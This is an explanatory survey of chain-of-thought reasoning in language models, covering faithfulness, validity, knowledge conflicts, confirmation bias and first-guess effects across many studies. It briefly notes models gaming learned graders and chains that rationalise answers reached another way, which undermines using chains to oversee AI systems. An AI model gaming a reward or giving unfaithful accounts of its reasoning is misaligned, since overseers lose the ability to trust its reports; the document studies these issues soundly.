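# The reliability of chain-of-thought reasoning in language models and its corruption by internal knowledge

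## Chains of thought, stored knowledge and what "reliable" can mean

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It can include intermediate results, recalled facts, checks and occasional false starts. Models that write one solve many problems they would get wrong if they answered immediately, especially in mathematics and logic. The chain also looks like an explanation, and people use it as one to find out why a program failed or whether an AI system is misbehaving. How reliable it is as an explanation depends a good deal on what the model learned in training. That knowledge can distort the steps, override facts stated in the question, or determine the answer before the model writes the first step.

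### How a model writes a chain

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute.

A language model can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations in one pass through its layers, however hard the question. Writing out steps gets around this limit. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning in models, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe two gains: each token brings another pass through all the layers, and the text already written works as an external memory.

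In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper that also surveys 1,000 papers on the technique, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. When the model reaches the last sum, 13 is already in its input, so it need not work out the root again. The number of steps can also grow with the difficulty of the problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, regard this as the main reason to let models reason in text at all.

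The input to a language model doesn't mark which reasoning steps the model wrote itself. Alona Fyshe explains in Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) that researchers can stop a model, alter its chain of thought and restart it, and the model cannot tell the altered text from its own. Intervention tests, which edit or cut steps to see whether the answer changes, rely on this.

The technique became popular as a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked examples before each question, eight of them for most of the arithmetic tests. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The worked answer includes the step 5 + 6 = 11, while an ordinary prompt would give only the 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model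 answered 27 after ordinary examples, but after worked examples it wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models without retraining. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) wrote fluent but illogical chains and gained nothing.

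A reasoning model writes a long chain without any such prompt because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one training method in detail. For each training question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning between a pair of tags and its answer after them. A simple program rewarded correct final answers and, separately, correct formatting. The training procedure then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts are well formatted and 4 are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the right ones more likely. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens,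 and the word "wait" suddenly became frequent in them.

No part of that reward depends on the reasoning steps. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned grader for the reasoning, because models tend to find ways to score well with such graders without doing the task. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the work for *Nature*, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that every token in a successful attempt shares the reward, including tokens in dead ends. DeepSeek did later add a reward for staying in one language, because the chains had mixed English and Chinese. This made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

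### Stored knowledge and supplied facts

The triangle question gives two lengths and a right angle, but Pythagoras' theorem has to come from the model's training. Facts and associations of this kind are stored in the model's parameters, or weights, and are called parametric or internal knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) represents a stored fact as a triple such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimates, from models trained on controlled data, that a model can hold about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Other estimates are higher, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits. It also reports that researchers have traced individual facts to particular places in the network and edited them there.

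A user can read the facts in a prompt, correct them and replace them for the next question, whereas nobody has a list of what the weights hold, which dates from training. The model uses both in the same pass, and a step such as "the hypotenuse is 13" doesn't show whether it came from the two lengths in the prompt or from memory. It could have come from memory, since 5, 12 and 13 are a standard textbook triple.

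A disagreement between the prompt and a model's stored knowledge is called a knowledge conflict. *MillStone* (2025) reports that the term is also used for contradictions between two passages in a prompt, or between two stored facts that surface under different wordings. Models should not always favour the prompt over stored knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) found that pushing models to rely more on the prompt could help or harm, depending on whether the task called for outside knowledge. A model has a knowledge bias only when its answer should depend on the question and the evidence given, but stored knowledge pushes it towards a different answer. Suppose a right triangle has one leg of 5 cm and a *hypotenuse* of 12 cm. The remaining side is √119, about 10.9 cm, and the perimeter is about 27.9 cm. A model that strongly associates 5 and 12 with 13 may still drift towards 30 cm, the perimeter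 of a 5-12-13 triangle.

A chain of thought can also help a model retrieve stored knowledge. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the weights, and therefore the stored knowledge, stayed the same. With reasoning on, the models recalled facts that they practically never produced with it off, even over 100 attempts. Much of the gain came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. When those facts were invented, the final answer was more often wrong. Once a recalled fact is in the chain, it is part of the model's input, just like the user's text.

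Some of the gain from reasoning did not depend on the content of the chain. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the chains of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, accuracy on one set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, though real chains did better. Wei and colleagues tried something similar in 2022 with rows of dots and found no benefit on word problems. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks and models differ.

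### Correct, valid, faithful

A "reliable" chain of thought may mean one that is followed by a correct answer, one that is valid, or one that is faithful. In a valid chain, the steps follow from one another and from the premises. A faithful chain correctly describes what caused the answer. The triangle shows how each of these properties can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the user misread a drawing and typed 5 cm for a leg that is really 9 cm. The model applies Pythagoras' theorem to the figures it was given, and its answer of 30 cm comes from that calculation. The chain is valid and faithful, but the answer is wrong, because the triangle in the drawing has sides of 9, 12 and 15 cm and a perimeter of 36 cm.

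Now suppose the question is accurate, but the model uses the false rule that the hypotenuse is always 1 cm longer than the longer leg. The rule happens to give the right answer for this triangle, 13, and for a triangle with legs 3 and 4, but for legs of 8 and 15 it gives 16 instead of 17. If the chain states the rule, the answer is correct and the chain is faithful but invalid.

A chain can be unfaithful even when every step and the answer are correct. This happens if the model retrieves the answer, 30, from memory because it met the exercise many times in training, but still writes out the squares and the root. These steps are a post-hoc rationalisation, written to justify an answer that was reached another way, and checking the mathematics will not reveal this. Barez and colleagues give another example, in which a chain first calculates the hypotenuse as 16 and later adds up the sides using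 13, without comment. The answer is correct, but the chain is neither valid nor faithful, since following the written steps would give 33.

Correct answers sometimes come with invalid chains. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led to correct answers on GSM8K and found two that had reached them by coincidence. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems, so a program could check each chain against the known quantities and their dependencies. They trained small models on valid chains only. On problems no longer than those in training, correctness and validity nearly coincided. On the hardest problems, where the model got 58% of answers right, 31.6% of those right answers had an invalid chain. More than half of these invalid chains had no errors in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in a step. For example, a step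 might use the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still get the right sum because both happened to be 21. Such coincidences are more likely here than in ordinary mathematics, because every quantity in these problems is a whole number from 0 to 22.

The figure looks lower for large current models. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answer was correct in 154 solutions, and 24 of those, about 16%, contained a false step. The labels count any false claim, even if the answer does not depend on it. The physicists and AI annotators checked the solutions separately and agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

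Another measure is the share of flawed chains that still reach the right answer. It was 22% (24 of 107) among Yeadon and colleagues' solutions and 49.5% in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied texts. In some of the GRACE cases, the model skips the text and uses a memorised fact that happens to agree with the expected answer.

*GRACE* calls such steps unfaithful, meaning unfaithful to the text, which is closer to what validity means here. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead call a model faithful when its answer agrees with the reasoning it has just written. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, measure behavioural faithfulness, which is whether a model's chains and answers stay consistent across controlled pairs of questions. They describe it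 as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computation. A percentage of "unfaithful" chains therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the paper uses. Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments do not measure faithfulness.

### Four criteria for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to give a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that gets the important causes right but need not report every internal operation. They break this requirement into four criteria.

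*Causal relevance* applies to individual steps. If replacing a step with its negation doesn't change the model's answer, the step was not causally relevant. *Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning in the chain. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may derive the 13 correctly, then copy the planted sum into its last step and answer 32. In that case, the reasoning it wrote out is not the fundamental reason for the answer. *Completeness* requires the chain to disclose every critical cause, so this chain also fails because it never mentions the planted line.

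*Soundness* means that the reasoning meets the accepted standards for its subject, such as logic in a proof or the applicable law in a legal argument. Barez and colleagues do not strictly require a faithful chain to be sound, because a model can reason badly, and an accurate account of bad reasoning will include its mistakes. If a model relies on the false rule about the longer leg, a faithful chain states that rule. If the model used that rule but wrote down Pythagoras' theorem instead, its chain would be sound but not faithful.

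Their text is not quite consistent on this, since it later calls the four criteria jointly necessary. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if relevance, dependence and completeness determine whether a chain is faithful, and soundness is an additional requirement for users who want the model's actual reasoning to be good as well as visible.

### Prior belief and the two stages

Stored knowledge can interfere while the model writes the steps, and again when it turns them into an answer. Wan and colleagues separate these with a formula. Let Q be the question, R the reasoning, A the answer and B the model's prior belief, the answer it favours before it has written any reasoning. Then

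P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

The left side is the probability that the model writes this particular chain and gives this particular answer. It equals the probability of writing the chain multiplied by the probability of giving the answer once the chain is there. B appears in both factors, so belief can affect both how the model writes the steps and how it reads them. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and would hold even if belief had no influence, so we have to measure whether belief has an influence and at which stage.

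The triangle with a hypotenuse of 12 cm can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the familiar triple leads the model to treat 12 as a leg in 30% of its chains, and that all of these arrive at 13 and answer 30. The other 70% correctly reach 27.9, but in one out of ten of them the model still answers 30. It is then wrong 37% of the time. Errors in writing the chain account for 30 of those points, and errors in reading the answer from it account for 7. Checking the steps against the question would expose the writing errors, and comparing the last step with the answer would expose the reading errors.

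Nobody can observe the belief B directly. Wan and colleagues estimate it by having the model answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first and recording the probability it gives each option. They treat the belief as strong when most of the probability falls on one option and weak when it is spread out, and they measure this spread as entropy. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. The results are also harder to interpret because the question affects both the belief and the reasoning steps. This makes the question a confounder, meaning that the belief and the steps can vary together even if neither influences the other.

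*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws a related distinction between faithful reasoning, in which the prompt influences the chain and the chain influences the answer, and unfaithful reasoning, in which the prompt influences the answer directly. If a model's belief affects how it reads the steps, the belief creates a shortcut past the chain. If the belief affects only how the model writes the steps, the answer still depends on them, though the belief's influence may not be visible in them. If the belief strongly affects both, the steps favour the answer the model would have given anyway, so a reader sees no conflict between the steps and the answer.

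## How stored knowledge shapes the steps

Writing a chain of thought can help a model recall even a single fact. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The question needs no calculation or deduction, so it isn't obvious why writing anything down should help.

### How writing helps a model recall

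Gekhman and colleagues, who report this case, tested two Gemini models and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. They estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question would be right, for every *k* up to 100. Reasoning raised that chance for all three models on both sets. Breaking hard questions into parts does not seem to explain the improvement. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact, and reasoning did not clearly help more on the remaining, more complex questions, although there were few of them.

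Gekhman and colleagues proposed two other mechanisms. One is a computational buffer, in which the extra passes through the model's layers may help regardless of what the tokens are. The other is factual priming, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve.

Researchers tested for a buffer effect using a repeated "Let me think.", which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model might simply work better in its reasoning mode, so they also tried a single "Let me think." with that mode on. It did worse than the long filler, which suggests that length itself matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

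In the test for priming, a second model extracted the facts from each chain and deleted any that restated the question or gave away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered with reasoning off and the remaining facts listed in its prompt. It did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. In the Nepal case, the model named the tenth king when given a list of the first nine, but named the seventh when given meaningless text. On EntityQuestions, the list of facts worked as well as the full chain and used far fewer tokens.

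How much each mechanism appears to contribute depends on the measure used. In a separate comparison, ordinary chains of thought scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the earlier ones, filler alone produced most of the gain for a single attempt. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the facts, but their summary measure gives more weight to results over many attempts.

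Either way, the answers must already be in the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models store but cannot recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the text that preceded it in the source. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

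GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts by this test, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. The storage rates probably overstate how much the models store in general, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training data. Still, the gap between storage and recall explains how a chain of thought can improve factual answers without adding new information.

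### When the recalled facts are wrong

The model generates the facts that prime its answer, and it can hallucinate them. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in each chain. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

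Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues compared chains written for the same question. They plotted the success rate of the flawed chains against that of the clean ones and fitted a line to the points. A slope of 1 would suggest no difference, and they found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. The effect remains after this control but looks much smaller than in the raw figures. It may be smaller still, because each rate is based on a limited number of chains, and the resulting noise also lowers the slope. The audit shows only an association, because nobody planted false facts to see whether the answers changed.

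Checking the facts in a chain can still be useful. In a simulation that kept only chains whose facts all passed the check, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The check requires a source outside the chain.

Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for missing knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without a search tool, using increasing amounts of reasoning. For most of them, accuracy did not improve consistently, and several gave more wrong answers. This is compatible with the results on recall, because some reasoning could still beat none even though the gains from additional reasoning levelled off.

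When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned at high effort, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one chain of thought, it first suggested that an award came "maybe in 2005". It then cited a list of winners it had no way to consult and ended up fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. However, the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared about three times as many tokens into the chain. The model may have searched longer before finding a candidate, then spent most of the remaining chain repeating and defending it.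 That would still be a form of confirmation bias, but the percentages are not evidence that the model settled on an answer sooner.

Zhao and colleagues add a theoretical argument about facts that cannot be worked out from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. If a model's weights hold no information about such a fact, further computation by the same model cannot create it. A longer chain can recover a birthday that the model has stored but cannot easily reach. If the model never stored the birthday, a longer chain can still make a guess look better supported.

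### Measuring belief before the chain

To test whether a prior belief bends the steps, Wan and colleagues first calculate that belief from the model's direct answers to multiple-choice questions. For each option they average the log probabilities of its tokens, so that longer options are not at a disadvantage. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(Aᵢ | Q) = softmax[(1/T) × Σₜ log P(token t of Aᵢ | Q, earlier tokens of Aᵢ)]

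Here Aᵢ is the *i*th option and T is the number of tokens in it. Wan and colleagues then normalise the entropy of these probabilities, their measure of the belief's strength. For *n* options,

H = −(1 / log n) × Σᵢ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

A low H means a strong belief. Dividing by log *n* keeps H between 0 and 1, so questions with different numbers of options can be compared.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Summing −p log p over the options gives about 0.59, and dividing by log 4, about 1.39, gives an entropy of 0.42. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.92. The model favours the first option in both cases, but it is close to undecided in the second.

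Entropy doesn't show whether the belief is right. For that, Wan and colleagues define a question's empirical difficulty, where A* is the correct option:

D = max log P(Aᵢ | Q) − log P(A* | Q), taking the maximum over the wrong options

If the option at 0.85 is correct, D is log 0.05 − log 0.85, or about −2.8, and the question is easy for this model. If one of the options at 0.05 is correct, D is about +2.8, because the model is confidently wrong. For the undecided model, D is only about +0.3 if the option at 0.3 is correct. D depends on both the model and the question, so the same question can be easy for one model and hard for another.

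Wan and colleagues also had four stronger models identify which answer each chain supported, regardless of the original model's final answer, and took the majority vote. Comparing that answer with the original model's first guess shows whether the chain confirmed its belief, and comparing it with the final answer shows whether the model followed its own chain.

### Strong beliefs and one-sided chains

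The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, first directly and then with a chain of thought.

| Question set | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.711 → 0.690 | 0.705 → 0.742 | 0.623 → 0.766 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.651 → 0.653 | 0.564 → 0.631 | 0.542 → 0.643 |
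| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.804 → 0.796 | 0.721 → 0.757 | 0.666 → 0.713 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine facts) | 0.594 → 0.629 | 0.642 → 0.668 | 0.572 → 0.607 |
| StrategyQA with the facts supplied | 0.734 → 0.808 | 0.760 → 0.817 | 0.712 → 0.738 |
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.217 → 0.343 | 0.291 → 0.480 | 0.244 → 0.528 |

Chain-of-thought reasoning helped every model most on algebra. On CommonsenseQA, it made Mistral-7B slightly worse but improved OLMo2-7B by 14 points. Wan and colleagues attribute this difference to Mistral-7B's stronger beliefs, reflected in its much lower entropy on almost every dataset, which they say made chain-of-thought reasoning less likely to change its answers.

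The two versions of StrategyQA allow a more direct comparison. If bias enters when a model retrieves facts from memory, a chain should help more when the facts are supplied. With the facts supplied, the gain from a chain rose from 3.5 points to 7.4 for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B. Wan and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-7B was uncertain in a different way, in that several options seemed equally likely rather than equally unlikely, but they do not settle the question.

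To see how belief affects the steps, the study looked most closely at Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model's belief was strong, its chains were shorter and more likely to state a conclusion outright. More of each chain explained the answer it supported, and less explained why the alternatives were wrong. The chains also supported the model's first guess more often.

Agreement with the first guess is by itself weak evidence of bias, because a confident model is often right and a good chain should then agree with it. Questions on which the model is confidently wrong are more informative, and there the chains tended to leave the error in place. As empirical difficulty rose, final accuracy fell steadily, while the model's agreement with its own chain changed much less. Most of the additional errors therefore arose while the model was writing the chain.

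Belief also affected how the model used a finished chain. Wan and colleagues grouped the questions by entropy and tested, within each group, whether clearer and more relevant chains raised the probability of the predicted answer more. This link was stronger when the model's belief was weak. Yet the model also departed from its own chain more often when its belief was weak. The two findings are compatible because a chain written under a strong belief usually supports that belief, so the model has little reason to depart from it.

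Wan and colleagues gave one model's chains to another to create real disagreements. They chose questions on which the chain contained enough information to answer but contradicted the second model's first guess. When Mistral-7B read OLMo2-7B's chains for CommonsenseQA, it adopted the chain's answer 83% of the time if its own belief was weak and 51% if it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 78% and 50%. On SocialIQA, models with strong beliefs followed the chain only about 40% of the time.

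This is the closest the study comes to an intervention, because the reading model's belief can't have shaped a chain that another model wrote. But the score measures agreement with the chain, right or wrong. A model that rejects a flawed chain because its own belief is correct gets the same score as one that rejects a correct chain because its belief is wrong.

The other results are correlations, many of them between averages over groups of questions. Averaging removes noise, so it can make a relationship look stronger than it is for individual questions. The question also remains a confounder, since one with an obvious answer may produce both a strong belief and a short chain. The method covers only multiple-choice questions and a single, fairly short chain, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models, which can propose an answer, reject it and start again.

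### Evidence from newer models

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) ran a simpler version of the test on Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length, and on the instruction-following version of the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B. They had each model answer directly and then again with a full chain of thought, and counted how often a wrong first answer came back unchanged.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, Qwen3-8B repeated 26% of its initial errors and the larger model 32%. On DetectBench, which requires finding evidence in a text, both repeated about 35%. On MuSR, a set of puzzles told as stories, they repeated 62% and 59%, respectively.

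Some of the repeated errors on MuSR may be due to chance, because some questions have only two options, and a model that gets one of these wrong twice must give the same wrong answer both times. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, so a repeated error there is better evidence that something carried over from the first answer. Shen and Yao did not measure the strength of the first belief, however, so a gap in knowledge could still explain both errors.

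They also found a preference in the opposite direction. When Qwen3-8B reached one answer partway through its reasoning and another at the end, they asked it to choose between the two, unlabelled. It chose the later one more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer in 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. A first guess may often survive the chain, but when the chain moves away from an answer, the model rarely returns to it.

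Two other studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces confirmation bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tested conclusions that new evidence can overturn, as when a bird that presumably flies turns out to be a penguin. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the updates that weakened a conclusion, but gave the right verdict on the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

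*Failing to Falsify* (2026) used a game devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which the player must discover a hidden rule by proposing examples. A player with confirmation bias mostly proposes examples that fit its current theory and seldom tries to disprove it. Models found the rule more often with reasoning on, but they did not propose a larger share of examples that could prove them wrong. This result may differ from *DERELAB*'s because *DERELAB* supplies the contrary evidence, whereas in Wason's game the model has to look for it. Reasoning could help a model use contrary evidence without making it more likely to look for any.

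### First guesses and repeated checking

In reasoning models, a wrong guess can also affect a chain without affecting its answer. When DeepSeek-R1 counts the letter "r" in "strawberry", it works through the word and finds three, but then expresses doubt about the result and recounts several times. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced this behaviour to the model's first guess of two.

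They obtained the guess by closing the model's reasoning section before it had written any reasoning, which forced it to answer at once. Guesses vary, so they collected 64 for each question, using several wordings. They then measured how far the guesses deviated from the answer the model gave after normal reasoning. For numerical answers, this deviation is the average distance between the guesses and the final answer. If the final answer is 3 and the guesses are 2, 2, 2 and 3, the deviation is 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, it is the share of guesses that differ from the final answer.

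The guesses were often wrong. On a Chinese-language letter-counting test, DeepSeek-R1 was right 99.2% of the time after reasoning, but its most common guess was right only 55.8% of the time. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the figures were 76.7% and 3.3%. Dang and colleagues split each test in half by deviation. In their main results for three models on letter counting, logic and AIME problems, the chains in the high-deviation half were 21% to 43% longer.

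Harder questions could explain this, because they might produce both worse guesses and longer chains. Dang and colleagues therefore measured how far into the chain the model first reached an answer. That distance barely changed with the deviation. The extra length came after that first answer, along with more words such as "wait".

They then tried to establish the cause with two experiments on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt once the model had produced its first answer, and let it continue from its own reasoning alone. On the AIME 2024 problems, this cut the average output from 10,796 tokens to 7,706. An average of 5,023 tokens came before the first answer, so the deletion removed 53.5% of the text after it. On the other four tests, the cut was between 31% and 36%.

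Accuracy barely changed on letter counting and rose on the harder tests. On AIME 2025 it rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 30. Some of the gain came from chains that had previously got stuck repeating the same text and now reached an answer.

Deleting the question removes a bias, but it also stops the model from checking its work against the question, which might shorten a chain even if the first guess had no influence. A better sign that the guess was involved is that the difference in length between high-deviation and low-deviation chains shrank. On AIME 2024, high-deviation chains were 43.1% longer with the question and 12.5% longer without it.

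The other experiment changed the stored knowledge itself. When the model's guesses on a letter-counting question had been accurate, Dang and colleagues trained it on 50 differently worded statements of a wrong count and then asked the question again. When its guesses had been poor, they trained it on the right count. For comparison, they also trained it on statements about unrelated examples, to rule out training itself as the explanation for the result.

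| Training | Average length, unrelated statements | Average length, statements about the question | Accuracy, unrelated → about the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts, accurate first guesses | 355.5 tokens | 454.9 tokens | 89.5% → 83.4% |
| Right counts, poor first guesses | 600.8 tokens | 412.1 tokens | 67.0% → 76.6% |

False knowledge made the chains 28% longer and true knowledge made them 31% shorter. Wan and colleagues could show only a correlation between beliefs and steps, but here the researchers changed what the model had learned, and the steps changed as a result. The shifts in accuracy show that the planted knowledge sometimes affected the answer too. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task, and training a model on 50 versions of a statement may make it learn that statement more strongly than it learns most facts.

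Dang and colleagues also looked for where the guess re-enters the chain. They examined attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it computes the next one. The model gave the question little attention during most of the reasoning, but when it was about to write a word such as "wait", that attention rose to more than four times its usual level, mainly in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the model returns to the question to determine whether it has finished, and that this revives the guess. The pattern is consistent with their explanation, but a careful check of the work would also involve looking back at the question.

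The influence of the guess is hard to remove. Dang and colleagues tried four existing methods for shortening chains, two that retrain the model and two that intervene while it generates text. All four shortened the letter-counting chains, but chains with high deviation were still 27% to 46% longer than the others, compared with 31.5% longer before the methods were applied.

### Where chains help and where they hurt

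Step-by-step reasoning usually overrode the model's first guess in letter counting, but often failed to do so on questions of everyday knowledge. In a counting task, the question determines the steps. The model spells out the word, marks each "r" and reaches a total that can contradict its guess. On CommonsenseQA, the steps are themselves recalled associations. If "making music" seems the obvious answer to a question about playing the guitar, the model will tend to recall facts about music, with no calculation to contradict them.

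This helps to explain a pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

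The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 question sets gave a similar result. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, up to 95% of the improvement from chain-of-thought came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model first wrote its plan for a word problem as a short computer program. It then either gave the answer straight from the plan or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, ordinary software ran the program. For many models and tests, most of the gain from chain-of-thought came from working through the steps, and little came from having a plan. The software usually did better still. On this account, a chain helps mainly by letting a model carry out operations and keep track of the results, and belief is not part of the explanation.

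The two explanations fit together. Written arithmetic gives the model new intermediate results, each of which depends on the numbers in the question. A chain about everyday knowledge has fewer operations to carry out, and its steps come from the same memory as the first guess, so they do little to check that guess independently. Results on the version of StrategyQA that supplies the facts support this for two of Wan and colleagues' three models. Logic falls in between, perhaps because many logic problems describe familiar things, so the model can mistake a plausible conclusion for a valid one.

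Factual recall looks like an exception, since Gekhman and colleagues found clear gains on questions that required no calculation. Sprague and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier that were prompted to write chains, while Gekhman and colleagues used models trained to reason. The form of the questions may also matter. Most of the knowledge questions in the earlier work were multiple choice, so the right answer was already among the options. Calderon and colleagues found that models could recognise facts among options even when they struggled to produce them unaided, so a chain has less to recover when the options are given.

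Chain-of-thought reasoning can also make a model's answers much worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases among psychology tasks that people do worse when they think aloud. The models they tested are now old, but the causes of the failures are instructive.

In one task, models were given 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. On a smaller sample, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. In another task, models were shown a face and then had to pick it out from five similar ones. All six models tested did worse with a chain of thought, and GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

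Liu and colleagues point to the limits of language in both cases. Language is poor at describing fine visual differences and complicated statistical patterns, so a chain forces the model to work from a description that leaves out what matters. Knowledge bias is a less likely cause. The rules were invented for the test and the faces were computer-generated, so the model had no stored answer to fall back on.

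Stored knowledge may also let models benefit from a kind of reasoning that makes people perform worse. People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other when they explain how both might be true. On one version of this task, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% with chain-of-thought reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned formal logic from their training data, whereas the human participants were chosen for having no training in it. The effect varied, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.

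The case closest to knowledge bias involved lists of ten vehicles, each belonging to one of two groups. One feature predicted the group correctly for eight of the ten, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. The model went through the list repeatedly and saw the right label after each guess, so from the second round onwards its prompt contained every answer. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to get the whole list right when it answered directly and 12.5 when it used a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, its score levelled off at about eight out of ten, which is what relying on the predictive feature alone would give.

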